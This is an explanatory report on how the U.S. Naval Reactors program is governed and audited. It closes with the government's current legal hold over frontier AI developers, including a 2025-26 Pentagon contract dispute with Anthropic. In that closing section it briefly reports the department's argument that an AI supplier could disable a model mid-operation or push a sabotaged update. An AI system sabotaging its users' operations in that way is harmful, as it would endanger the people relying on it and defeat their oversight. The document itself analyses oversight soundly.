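The sailors who run a reactor at sea follow the Director's procedures because their superiors in the Navy order them to. The Director isn't one of those superiors, and the sailors don't work under a contract that Naval Reactors could enforce, so in the fleet he has to work through the Navy's own orders.

### A deputy commander with four stars

The Director heads the Nuclear Propulsion Directorate, code SEA 08, in the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. He is a deputy commander on the organisation chart, although he has four stars and NAVSEA's commander normally has three. NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Mission and Organization* (2021), a chapter from the manual for the Navy's offices at private shipyards, states that he reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and the Department of Energy on all nuclear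 propulsion matters.

As a deputy commander of NAVSEA, the director has a place inside the organisation that signs the shipbuilding contracts and manages the Navy's own yards. But he can also take a reactor problem to the Chief of Naval Operations without going through NAVSEA's commander.

Neither position gives him command of ships at sea. Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, decides how many ballistic missile submarines must be on patrol, according to *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

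### Control through Navy instructions

A Navy instruction is an order that stays in force until the Navy cancels or replaces it. The instructions that matter most to reactor crews have "OPNAV" in their titles, which means they come from the office of the Chief of Naval Operations and bind fleet commanders as well as crews. An older U.S. Navy maintenance manual lists one on running the plants, one on examining boards and one on trials. The table matches these and other Navy rules, by subject, to the parts of the 1982 order that support them.

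| Matter | Basis in the 1982 order | Navy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Section 7: operating practices and procedures | OPNAVINST C9210.2, the engineering manual for nuclear plants |
| Choice of officers | Section 7: concurrence in selection and assignment | Recruiting rules and the personnel manual |
| Training and qualification | Section 7: training, including the nuclear power schools | The personnel manual |
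| Examination of crews | Section 8: enforcing safety standards | OPNAVINST 3540.3, on examining boards |
| Sea trials | Section 7: testing and certification | OPNAVINST 9080.3, on tests and trials |

The Chief of Naval Operations could cancel any of these instructions. But the Secretary of the Navy would still have to assign the Director the same responsibilities, so any replacement instruction would have to leave him much the same authority.

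The C in the engineering manual's number marks it as Confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely it follows the order. Ships get technical support along with the procedures. Houston told the Senate that the laboratories and resident experts answer ships' technical questions throughout a ship's service life, which for a carrier is more than 50 years. Naval Reactors then circulates the resulting guidance.

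### Choosing and training officers

The U.S. Navy's *Program Authorization 100A* (2025) sets the requirements for college students and graduates who want to become nuclear officers. They need a year of calculus and a year of calculus-based physics, and they can enlist only if the Director accepts them. A candidate who got a D in calculus needs a waiver from the Director, but N133, a personnel office on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, can grant waivers for age.

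The Navy's personnel chief, not the Director, sets the quota for how many officers the program recruits, and a rear admiral on the personnel staff signed the recruiting rules. If the fleet is short of nuclear officers, the Director can keep rejecting applicants, but he needs the personnel staff's help to find more.

The U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Propulsion Training (Surface and Submarine)* (2019), an article in the personnel manual, also covers serving officers and midshipmen. A board screens their records and brings promising candidates to Washington for an interview with N133. The article doesn't mention an interview with the Director, but the staff probably hold the earlier interviews and leave the final decision to him, as in NASA's account.

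Officers chosen for submarines then spend six months in classes at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina, and six months learning to run a real reactor, either in Charleston or at West Milton, New York. The school is part of the Navy's training system, and a Naval Education and Training Command instruction sets out its functions. The prototype reactor at West Milton belongs to the Department of Energy. The Director is responsible for the training at both the school and the prototype.

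Officers have to pass another examination before they can serve as a ship's chief engineer. By then they have usually spent several years at sea.

### Examinations and sea trials

Examining boards test a crew as a group by watching it run drills, questioning sailors and checking records. The boards belong to the fleet commanders, but they apply Naval Reactors' standards, and Naval Reactors examines some crews itself.

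The U.S. Navy's *Volume II*, from an older edition of the fleet's maintenance manual, gives the schedule for examining the crew of a submarine that had spent more than six months in a shipyard. If Naval Reactors was going to conduct the examination, the crew's superiors inspected the crew six weeks before the reactor was due to go critical (start a self-sustaining chain reaction), and Naval Reactors examined the crew four weeks before. For the fleet's own post-overhaul examination, the inspection came four weeks before criticality and the examination two weeks before.

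The crew's superiors then certified it 35 days before sea trials. The agenda for the trials was due for approval five days later. NAVSEA was responsible for the propulsion tests and the Navy's missile office for the weapons tests. The dates may have changed, but the division of labour is typical. Naval Reactors makes decisions at the points that involve the reactor, and other offices handle the rest of the ship.

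When a crew does badly, the Director can report the result to the Chief of Naval Operations and withhold his concurrence in the captain's next nuclear job. The order doesn't let him relieve the captain, which is up to the fleet.

Judging by its title in NAVSEA's *Engineering and Technical Oversight* (2019), the trials instruction applies to nuclear ships after construction, refuelling, overhaul and other major work. The Director has no legal duty to go on sea trials himself, but Rickover routinely went on a new ship's first trials, and his successors have continued the practice. Early this year Houston joined the builder's trial of the carrier *John F. Kennedy*. Being aboard gives him no extra powers, but he hears about a problem at the same time as the captain and the shipbuilder, before anyone can play it down in a report.

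### Six shipyards with two kinds of owner

The Navy owns four of the six nuclear shipyards: Norfolk, Portsmouth, Puget Sound and Pearl Harbor. Their workers are mostly civil servants under naval officers, so the Director's requirements reach them as orders within the Navy. The other two are General Dynamics' Electric Boat and HII's Newport News Shipbuilding. The Navy can't give orders to a welder at either company, but Naval Reactors' requirements bind both companies because their shipbuilding contracts include them.

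Naval Reactors has a resident representative at each of the six yards. NAVSEA's manual makes this person responsible for independently reviewing all work connected with nuclear propulsion and grants "free access to all elements of the shipyard". The manual binds the Navy's own staff. On the Navy side, the order gives the Director direct access only to "Government personnel", so a private company's duty to let the representative in comes from its contract.

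These are senior jobs. A former representative at Norfolk held a senior executive post and reported directly to the Director, according to his NAVSEA biography. He was responsible for nuclear safety, emergency response and regulatory oversight at the shipyard, the nearby naval station and the submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, and oversaw crew training.

At a private yard, the Supervisor of Shipbuilding, not the representative, manages the contract. The Supervisor heads the Navy's resident contract office. NAVSEA says the Supervisors enforce the contracts and authorise more than $14 billion a year in progress payments to shipbuilders. Only officials with written authority from NAVSEA's contracts directorate can legally commit the government to a contract change.

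Suppose the representative at Electric Boat finds that a weld on a reactor pipe doesn't meet the specification. He tells the yard's managers, who will normally have it repaired without argument. If they refuse, he goes to the Supervisor, whose staff can reject the work and hold up payment. The representative can also call Washington, and the Director can refuse to let the reactor start until the company has repaired the weld.

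The Director has less control over the contract officials here than at Bettis and Knolls, where they work for him. The Supervisor reports to NAVSEA's directorate for industrial operations and has to consider the cost and delivery date of the whole ship. The manual says the representative's review does not "change or diminish" the Supervisor's responsibilities. A Supervisor worried about a late submarine might judge a doubtful weld differently from the Director, and they would have to settle the disagreement inside the Navy.

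Naval Reactors also sends inspectors from headquarters. In June 2018 a team from headquarters and the local office spent a week at Electric Boat evaluating how the company controlled radiation. Barrett (2018), writing for the company, reported that the team inspected work in progress and interviewed employees on the job. His account confirms that government engineers can question a private company's employees at work, but it isn't good evidence of how strict the inspectors were, because he was announcing that Electric Boat had passed.

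The requirements extend to suppliers that have no contract with the Navy, such as a small valve maker that deals only with HII's buyers. According to HII's *Procedure for Obtaining NAVSEA 08 Approval* (2024), a supplier needs approval from the Director's office at Naval Reactors before it handles naval nuclear information, such as drawings, on its own computers. It must apply at least 90 days ahead and identify the contract and the systems involved.

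### What changes when the company owns the site

The government could replace Fluor at the laboratories within months, but it couldn't do the same with Electric Boat at Groton. If the Navy ended its contract, Electric Boat's parent, General Dynamics, would still own the docks, cranes and building halls and employ the workforce. The only other American company that builds nuclear submarines is HII, which is already Electric Boat's subcontractor on the Columbia class, so a threat to take the work elsewhere isn't very convincing.

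The companies also depend on the Navy, the only American customer for nuclear submarines. They install the reactor, but they did not design it and cannot sell it to anyone else. Naval Reactors buys the main reactor equipment through a separate contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, and the Navy supplies it to the shipyard.

Naval Reactors' strongest power over a private yard is its ability to stop the work. Every week of delay also hurts the Navy, so the Director can stop work over a serious safety problem but would find it hard to justify doing so over bad record-keeping or slow hiring. At a laboratory, he can deal with such problems through his approval of the contractor's spending and managers.

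A private shipyard is a better comparison for an AI company than Bettis is, because both the shipyard and the AI company own their sites and employ their own engineers. Unlike Electric Boat, an AI company has many customers besides the government.

### The Columbia class

The Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines to replace the 14 that now carry its ballistic missiles. Its 2017 estimate for developing and buying them was $128 billion, according to GAO.

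The Department of Energy paid to develop the reactor. Houston says this work has taken more than two decades, which must include research on the technology before design of the submarine began. The work is nearly finished. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) lists $52.9 million for the Columbia reactor in 2024, $45.6 million in 2025 and a request for $35.3 million in 2026. In April Houston said that all the reactor components for the first submarine, including the core, would be in Connecticut this year.

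The Navy pays for the ship. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress provided the money for the first boat over three years and for the second over two. The Navy left gaps of several years between the first three boats, partly so it could fix any design problems it found while building the first.

The Navy also pays for the electric drive. In earlier American nuclear submarines, steam from the reactor plant spins a turbine, and gears slow the rotation to suit the propulsor, which pushes the submarine through the water. In the Columbia class, the turbine generates electricity for electric motors. Naval Reactors is testing the system at a site in Philadelphia.

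This puts the boundary between the two budgets in the middle of the propulsion system. The Department of Energy paid to develop the reactor that supplies the steam, and the Navy pays for the equipment that turns the steam into motion. If the motors drew power in a way that the reactor plant handled badly, an engineer might fix the problem in either the motors or the plant. If the two offices had separate heads, each would have a reason to prefer the fix that the other paid for. The Director is responsible for both offices, so he gains nothing by shifting the cost between them.

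The reactor core is an even better example. It should last as long as the submarine, more than 40 years, so the Navy won't have to take each boat out of service for a long refuelling halfway through its life. GAO says the Navy expects fewer and shorter maintenance periods, which is why 12 new submarines can do the work of 14 old ones. The Department of Energy puts the savings at more than $40 billion. It paid for the research, but nearly all the savings go to the Navy. An Energy official with no stake in the fleet could easily have spent the research money on something else.

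Having one Director didn't guarantee candour. In 2017, GAO found that the reactor and the electric power system still needed testing to show that they would work as expected. It criticised the Navy for leaving them off its 2015 list of critical technologies, because the omission could have kept Congress from understanding the risks before it committed large sums. GAO was criticising the Navy's assessment as a whole, but the Director was responsible for both systems.

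Having two budgets also makes the program vulnerable, because separate subcommittees in Congress handle the Energy and Navy money, and a cut by either can delay the same submarine. On the Energy side, the Director's request is a small part of a budget that mostly pays for nuclear weapons. Williams (2026), the NNSA's Administrator, asked for $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, and the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives Naval Reactors' share as $2.39 billion, or about 7 per cent. The department also wants to merge the Columbia reactor's budget line with two larger ones, which would let the Director move money among the three more easily but make the reactor's cost harder for Congress to follow.

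### If either half stood alone

With only his Navy post, the Director could still write procedures, reject officers and send representatives to the shipyards. He would lose the laboratories, the prototype at West Milton and the Department of Energy research budget. If a ship reported a faulty pump, he could tell crews to run it more slowly, but he would have to ask another department to redesign the pump and wait behind its other projects. Rickover was in much the same position in 1948.

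If the director held only his Energy Department post, he could redesign and test the pump, but he couldn't order the fleet to change its procedures in the meantime or make a shipyard install the new pump. He would also know less about what had gone wrong, because the crews and shipyards would no longer report to him.

Houston describes two recent refuellings that needed both halves of Naval Reactors. The office had not refuelled a Los Angeles-class submarine for nearly 15 years when it refuelled USS *Cheyenne* and USS *Hampton* with cores that had been in storage for decades. It needed reactor designers to decide whether the old cores were still good, and authority over the shipyard to train it for a job that many of its workers had never seen.

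Two departments can, however, share a weapon system without one official in charge of both parts, as they do with the missiles the Columbia class will carry. The Navy is responsible for the missiles and the Department of Energy for the warheads on them. Different officials run the two programs and coordinate through the Nuclear Weapons Council, and the arrangement has lasted for decades. It probably works because the crew doesn't operate the warhead. The department can maintain it on a schedule and hand it over, whereas a crew runs its reactor every day and may need an answer from the designers before the next watch.

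## Exemptions from other regulators and the checks that remain

A power company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor. The NRC is an independent agency that inspects civilian reactors and writes their safety rules. Naval Reactors needs no NRC licence, ashore or at sea. Most other nuclear and workplace safety regulators also have no authority over it, so the Director usually makes the final decision on whether a naval reactor is safe.

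| Rule or regulator | Its usual job | Text of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| NRC licensing, 42 U.S.C. 2140 | Approves the building and operation of reactors | No licence for facilities "under contract with and for the account of the Commission", or for Defense Department reactors |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 42 U.S.C. 2286g | Reviews safety at the Department of Energy's defense sites | Leaves out "any facility or activity covered by Executive Order No. 12344" |
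| Nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830.2(b) | Makes the department's contractors analyse hazards and control quality | Leaves out activities "under the authority of the Director, Naval Nuclear Propulsion" |
| Enforcement rule, 10 CFR 820.1(c) | Sets procedures for interpreting safety rules and granting exemptions | The Director issues the interpretations and exemptions for naval work |
| Worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851.2(a)(2) | Protects contractors' employees from ordinary workplace hazards | Leaves out sites "operated under the authority of the Director, Naval Nuclear Propulsion" |
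| DOE directives | Set the department's internal requirements | The Director applies them "as deemed appropriate" |

### The department's own rules

The Department of Energy wrote several of these exemptions itself, but it had little choice, because Section 5 of the 1982 order requires the Secretary to let the Director set and enforce safety standards for naval reactors. The naval exclusion from the nuclear safety rule is one line in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.830.2 Exclusions*. If the Secretary deleted it, Bettis would have two sets of standards from two authorities, and the Director could object that the change conflicted with an order that has the force of statute.

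The worker safety exclusion in *10 C.F.R. § 851.2* has a firmer basis. In 2002 Congress told the Department of Energy to write the worker safety rule and exempted the naval program from it in the same section, as the text in Counsel Stack shows.

According to GAO's *Naval Reactors* (2024), DOE grants Naval Reactors "equivalencies", which let the office meet the goal of a DOE directive by another route, described in an implementation bulletin that the office writes. The Director therefore can't ignore a directive, but he decides what counts as an adequate substitute.

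Congress has also used the 1982 order outside regulation, in the law that compensates sick nuclear workers. That law's definition of a "Department of Energy facility", as printed by CustomsMobile, excludes buildings and operations covered by the order. A Bettis employee who blames a cancer on radiation at work therefore can't use that definition to claim compensation, although a worker at a weapons plant can.

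### Why naval reactors need no licence

The licence exemption is older than the 1982 order and doesn't depend on it. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and required them to get licences. It excluded the government's own reactors from the licence requirement in what is now 42 U.S.C. 2140.

Two clauses of that section (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2140*) cover the naval program. The first exempts facilities that a contractor builds or operates for "the Commission". In 1954 this meant the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories the Department of Energy has since inherited, so the clause covers the prototypes. The second exempts reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military use, and their use by the department "or a contractor thereof". Electric Boat can therefore test a submarine's reactor at Groton without a licence.

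When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave the licensing work to the new NRC. It also put a few kinds of government facility under the NRC, including demonstration power reactors and long-term stores for highly radioactive waste, but not naval prototypes. The NRC repeats the military exemption in its own rules, under eCFR's *§ 50.11 Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*. The ships still wouldn't need licences if Congress repealed the 1982 order, although the Director would lose his protected position.

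The NRC regulates the private companies that make the program's fuel and reactor cores. Its exemption for the Energy Department's main contractors, as printed by FindLaw, applies to work at sites the government owns or controls. The fuel makers own their factories, which is probably why the exemption doesn't cover them. These companies answer to the NRC for handling uranium safely and to the Director for making the cores correctly.

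The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the other outside body that might have reviewed the program. Congress created it in 1988, after years of trouble in the nuclear weapons complex. In 1987, GAO told a Senate committee that it had issued more than 20 reports on the complex, which described unresolved safety and environmental problems. The board investigates and makes recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must answer in public, but it can't fine anyone or close a plant. Congress limited the board to "defense nuclear facilities" and defined that term in the U.S. Code to exclude everything covered by the 1982 order.

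### A power to fine contractors

The 1982 order gave the Director no power to fine a company. In 1988 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Amendments Act, which lets the Department of Energy fine a contractor that breaks nuclear safety requirements if the government has agreed to pay for the contractor's accidents. For naval work, the current regulations (eCFR) give the Director the role of the department's head of enforcement.

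In the Department of Energy's *Price Anderson Amendments Act of 1988* (1994), Admiral Bruce DeMars, then the Director, explained how he would use the power. He would enforce requirements in manuals and specifications that his headquarters had approved. He wrote that their military content excused him from the usual public rulemaking. The maximum fine was then $100,000 per violation. He intended to rely on the contract and daily supervision, and to fine a company only in "an egregious situation substantially beyond the ability of established means to rectify".

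The contractor's fault also had to be clear, and DeMars would consider whether Naval Reactors staff had known about the conduct or approved it. That is fair to the contractor, but it means the Director has to judge his own staff before he can punish the company. DeMars also would not fine a company for exceeding the program's own radiation limit, or count it as a violation, if the company stayed within the higher federal limit.

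A contractor that disputes a fine can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and nobody who investigated or prosecuted the case may help decide it. DeMars confirmed that naval contractors would have these rights.

### Environmental law

The Director has no exemption from the main environmental statutes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states inspect the laboratories and prototype sites and issue permits for their emissions. GAO (1991) reports that New York's environmental agency inspected Knolls and its West Milton site 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990 and found nothing reportable. Pennsylvania issued Bettis a notice of violation in July 1990 because waste from earlier decades had polluted the groundwater.

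Only the President can exempt a federal site from the main laws on water pollution and hazardous waste. He must find that the exemption is in the country's paramount interest, and it normally lasts a year at a time. But these laws cover chemicals better than radioactivity. In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use the water pollution law to control radioactive materials already regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. A state inspector therefore has more power to act on solvent in a stream near Bettis than on a trace of radioactive metal.

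### How Idaho stopped the Navy's fuel

The most serious outside challenge to the program came from the state of Idaho and concerned environmental review. Naval Reactors sends its ships' spent fuel to Idaho by rail and stores it there. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. By the early 1990s the Department of Energy was storing spent fuel from several sources in Idaho, and Governor Cecil Andrus was fighting the shipments in court.

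In June 1993, in *Public Service Co. of Colorado v. Andrus*, Judge Harold Ryan ruled that the department had not properly studied the effects of bringing this fuel to Idaho. He barred further shipments, including the Navy's, until it did. Without somewhere to send used cores, the Navy could not keep refuelling ships and retiring old ones on schedule. That August it had to negotiate with Andrus for permission to send a limited number of shipments it considered essential.

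The 1982 order makes the Director responsible for protecting the environment from naval reactors, but it doesn't exempt the Navy or the Department of Energy from an Act of Congress that applies to federal agencies generally.

The Department of Energy finished its study in April 1995. Idaho, now under Governor Phil Batt, kept up its opposition until October, when the state, the department and the Navy signed a settlement that the court made into an order. The main terms, including changes that the parties agreed in 2008, are in GAO's account:

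- Idaho accepts up to 1,135 shipments of spent fuel over 40 years, of which 575 may come from the Navy.
- The Navy may send a running average of no more than 20 shipments a year.
- Naval fuel that arrived before 2026 must generally leave Idaho by 2035.
- After 2035 the Navy may keep no more than 9 metric tons there, for examination and onward shipment.
- Idaho can charge the Navy $60,000 a day if it is late in moving fuel from pools of water into dry storage.

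The daily penalty would come to about $22 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Naval Reactors' Energy Department budget, and the Navy owes it only if Congress provides the money. The 1995 settlement also provides for a halt to shipments if the Navy fails to meet its obligations. A halt would harm the Navy much more than the penalty, and the Navy has already experienced the effects of an earlier one.

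The 2035 deadline now looks very hard to meet. Naval Reactors was managing 41 metric tons of spent fuel in Idaho in 2024, and the Department of Energy had no formal plan for a permanent repository. The office can prepare the fuel for removal but can't create a place to send it. It will probably have to ask Idaho for new terms, as it did in 1993 and 2008.

A state might find it harder to get such an order today. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court gave great weight to senior officers' statements about military readiness and lifted restrictions that a lower court had put on the Navy's sonar training off California. A judge who found that the Navy had broken the law over spent fuel might now order a new study and let the rail shipments continue in the meantime.

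### The 1991 safety audit

Congress can also question the Director at hearings, cut his budget or have its audit agency, GAO, review Naval Reactors. GAO can't order the office to do anything, but its auditors can read classified records, which makes them almost the only outsiders who can check the office's statements about itself.

In August 1989 Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee, asked GAO to investigate allegations about Knolls, including excessive radiation doses, unsafe reactor designs and careless handling of asbestos. The auditors worked from January 1990 to February 1991. They wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors and offered to hear from them outside working hours at an office in Albany. GAO's own nuclear engineer reviewed the prototypes' designs. The auditors also read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports, checked the dose records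 of 153 workers and took 57 air samples for asbestos.

They found no basis for the allegations. The dose records and reports they reviewed, which went back to 1967, showed no one over the federal limit of 5 rem a year, and no prototype had had an accident that damaged its fuel. Most of the incidents were trivial. In one, a student removed the wrong fuses and the reactor shut itself down, as designed.

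The auditors did find one serious lapse. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at West Milton worked in air with asbestos levels above the federal exposure limits. A board of five Naval Reactors representatives investigated and blamed weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Knolls then rebuilt its asbestos program on the model of its radiation controls.

GAO also counted the program's internal checks. Over three years, the field offices carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work, and headquarters carried out 28. At the Idaho site, the contractor recorded 199 radiological deficiencies in one month, virtually all minor. The number of audits doesn't prove that they were good, but the recording of so many minor deficiencies suggests that the site wasn't trying to look perfect.

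Naval Reactors did less well on secrecy. Of thousands of classified documents, the auditors questioned the classification of 11, and Naval Reactors agreed that six should not have been classified. One of the 11 concerned an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. GAO saw no attempt to hide safety problems, but it thought the secrecy had added to public mistrust, especially around Knolls.

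The audit is good evidence about the laboratories and prototypes in 1990, but it is now 35 years old. The auditors did not examine ships at sea or the shipyards, and they took much of their evidence from records the program had written.

### The 2024 audit of the fuel building

GAO's audit of a construction project in Idaho was much less favourable. Naval Reactors is building a new facility there to unload and package spent fuel, because the present one dates from the 1950s and can't unload the long containers that carry fuel from aircraft carriers.

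| Estimate | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | $1.69 billion | Third quarter of fiscal year 2025 |
| October 2019 | $2.06 billion | Third quarter of fiscal year 2026 |
| July 2021 | $2.33 billion | Third quarter of fiscal year 2026 |
| October 2022 | $3 billion | Fourth quarter of fiscal year 2028 |

Naval Reactors was preparing a fourth revision when GAO reported in December 2024. GAO put the total increase at more than $2 billion, which presumably includes growth expected in that revision.

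The auditors compared the 2022 estimates with GAO's published guides to good practice and scored each practice from 1 to 5. The cost estimate "partially met" the standards for being comprehensive and credible. It left out the cost of running the building, and nobody independent of the project had estimated the cost since 2018. The schedule was comprehensive enough, but Naval Reactors had not analysed the risk of delay.

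The quality of the work was also poor. The foundation cracked, and work stopped for about four months in 2022. The construction manager's audit that February listed 26 findings against the concrete contractor. Fluor had complained in April 2020 that its construction subcontractor was slow to correct faults. It made a similar complaint in September 2023, when some corrections were one or two years overdue.

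The Department of Energy's project management directive requires an independent root-cause analysis when a project exceeds its approved cost or schedule, and its quality directive requires independent assessments. Naval Reactors' bulletins, which replace those directives, did not address either requirement. Naval Reactors relied on Fluor to explain the overruns, and managers on the project signed the explanations. Naval Reactors officials told GAO that they supervised the contractors intrusively themselves and did not need outsiders to do it.

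The NNSA accepted all six of GAO's recommendations but said Naval Reactors had already carried out the two that called for independent reviews. GAO disagreed, because the reviewers answered to the project's managers. GAO's public list shows all six recommendations as open, although its notes on them date from November 2024.

### The 2026 audit of the cleanup

GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) was more favorable to Naval Reactors. Naval Reactors estimated that cleaning up its four Energy Department sites would cost $6.5 billion. In 2019 it had handed the demolition of disused buildings to the department's clean-up office, which expects to do the planned work for about $1 billion. Naval Reactors' estimate for the same work was $5.8 billion in 2025 dollars, so the expected saving is $4.8 billion.

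GAO compared the two offices' plans and estimates, interviewed officials and visited three of the four sites. It concluded that the partnership was on track to save billions. The best evidence is the demolition of the *Nautilus* prototype, which cost the clean-up office $117 million against an estimate of $870 million. But Naval Reactors officials said their estimates were an upper limit and did not regard the 2018 baseline as a direct measure of what the work would have cost them. The saving is probably smaller than $4.8 billion.

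Part of the saving came from dropping Naval Reactors' own strict standards, which were suited to working buildings and could require crews to remove individual sources of radioactivity before demolition. The clean-up office instead matched its precautions to the hazard in each part of a building, and Naval Reactors adopted a similar approach in July 2019. Naval Reactors had also often spent demolition money on other building projects, and at its earlier level of funding the work would have taken more than 100 years.

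The clean-up office now aims to finish by 2035. Naval Reactors expects to be $64 million to $82 million short in each of the final five years, so work on some of the buildings may be delayed.

### The argument over self-regulation

Naval Reactors writes the safety rules, decides what they mean, grants exceptions to them and punishes violations. Congress abandoned a similar arrangement for civilian power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the agency both promoted and regulated reactors. The Director has a comparable conflict of interest, since he must deliver reactors on time and also decide whether they are safe enough. Most of the rules are secret, so an outside engineer can't point out a mistake that the Director's engineers have missed.

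Defenders of the program can point to its safety record. Naval Reactors reports that none of its reactors has ever had an accident, and GAO confirmed this for the prototypes, which had run for 247 reactor-years by 1990. Defenders can also argue that outside regulation would blur the Director's sole responsibility for failures, since he could blame the NRC if it had approved a pump that later failed.

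The record is impressive, but it is too short to show that naval reactors meet the NRC's goal for civilian plants, which is no more than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. They may well be safer than that. As a rule of thumb, if no accident has happened in a given number of reactor-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, at 95 per cent confidence. For the prototypes, that upper limit is one accident in about 80 reactor-years. For the whole program, which has now run for more than 7,000 reactor-years, it is about one in 2,300.

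"Reactor accident" is also a narrow category. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a burst pipe had probably let in seawater, which shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the ship without the power to surface. The reactor worked as designed, so the case doesn't count against the record. Rickover nevertheless changed the procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

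Naval Reactors has often asked for outside review, so we can't tell from its record what would happen without any. It sent its early prototype designs to the civilian regulators and later asked the NRC to review major changes. The NRC once objected that a prototype would release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors had the prototype modified. These reviews were voluntary, so a less careful Director could stop asking for them.

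The weapons complex is the most useful comparison because for decades it belonged to the same department as Naval Reactors and also regulated its own nuclear safety. Its record was bad enough that Congress created a safety board, so exemption from outside regulators can't explain why Naval Reactors was safe. Naval Reactors' engineers, training, funding and control over who operates the reactors are better explanations, though nobody can separate their effects.

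Holding one person accountable also seems to work better for some failures than others. The public would blame the Director for a reactor accident, which could also end the Navy's access to foreign ports. A cracked foundation in Idaho costs taxpayers money but attracts little attention, so he has less reason to look for bad news about it. The 2024 audit fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the department's other large construction projects have also run far over budget, even with independent reviews.

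Congress could add an outside reviewer without taking decisions away from the Director. If it deleted the naval exclusion from the safety board's statute, the board could inspect the prototypes and the fuel facilities in Idaho and make recommendations. The Director could still reject them with the Secretary's support. The board's staff already work with classified information about nuclear weapons, so secrecy would be a weak objection. The ships would remain outside the board's jurisdiction, since the statute covers only facilities under the Secretary of Energy.

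## What legal hold the US government has over AI developers now

No federal official has the Director's powers over a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Congress has not required these companies to get a licence, submit a design or admit an inspector before they train or release a model. Officials can use other powers, but Congress wrote most of them with weapons suppliers, factories and exporters in mind.

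| Legal source | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | Set terms for the AI the government buys, or stop buying it | Covers only what the government buys |
| Supply chain laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Keep a supplier out of certain government systems | No say over how the supplier works |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first, demand information, perhaps force a sale | Weak for products a company doesn't make; temporary |
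| Export controls | Restrict foreigners' access to a model | No power over Americans' access |
| State laws | Demand published safety plans and incident reports | No approval of models; Congress could override them |
| Executive Order 14409 and testing agreements | Test models before release | Voluntary |

### A contract dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now also calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). One was Anthropic, whose Claude models defense and intelligence agencies had already used for about a year.

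Fluor's contracts for the naval laboratories mostly restrict Fluor, whereas the terms that caused trouble with Anthropic restricted the government. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the department used the model.

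In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The department held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto uses the law allows.

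On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either designate it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

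After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology. He gave departments that needed time to switch six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. Agencies complied within days. The NNSA, to which Naval Reactors belongs, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

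### How the courts ruled

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from such systems after consulting procurement officials, finding in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notifying Congress.

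The department set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access a model once the department has installed it. The department then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. That is a reasonable worry about any AI supplier, since nobody can fully inspect a large model. But the department conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other companies' models, and it already tested each new version before using it.

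On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation didn't meet the terms of section 3252, and that the section didn't allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott the company. The evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin cancelled the designation and barred agencies from carrying out the President's directive.

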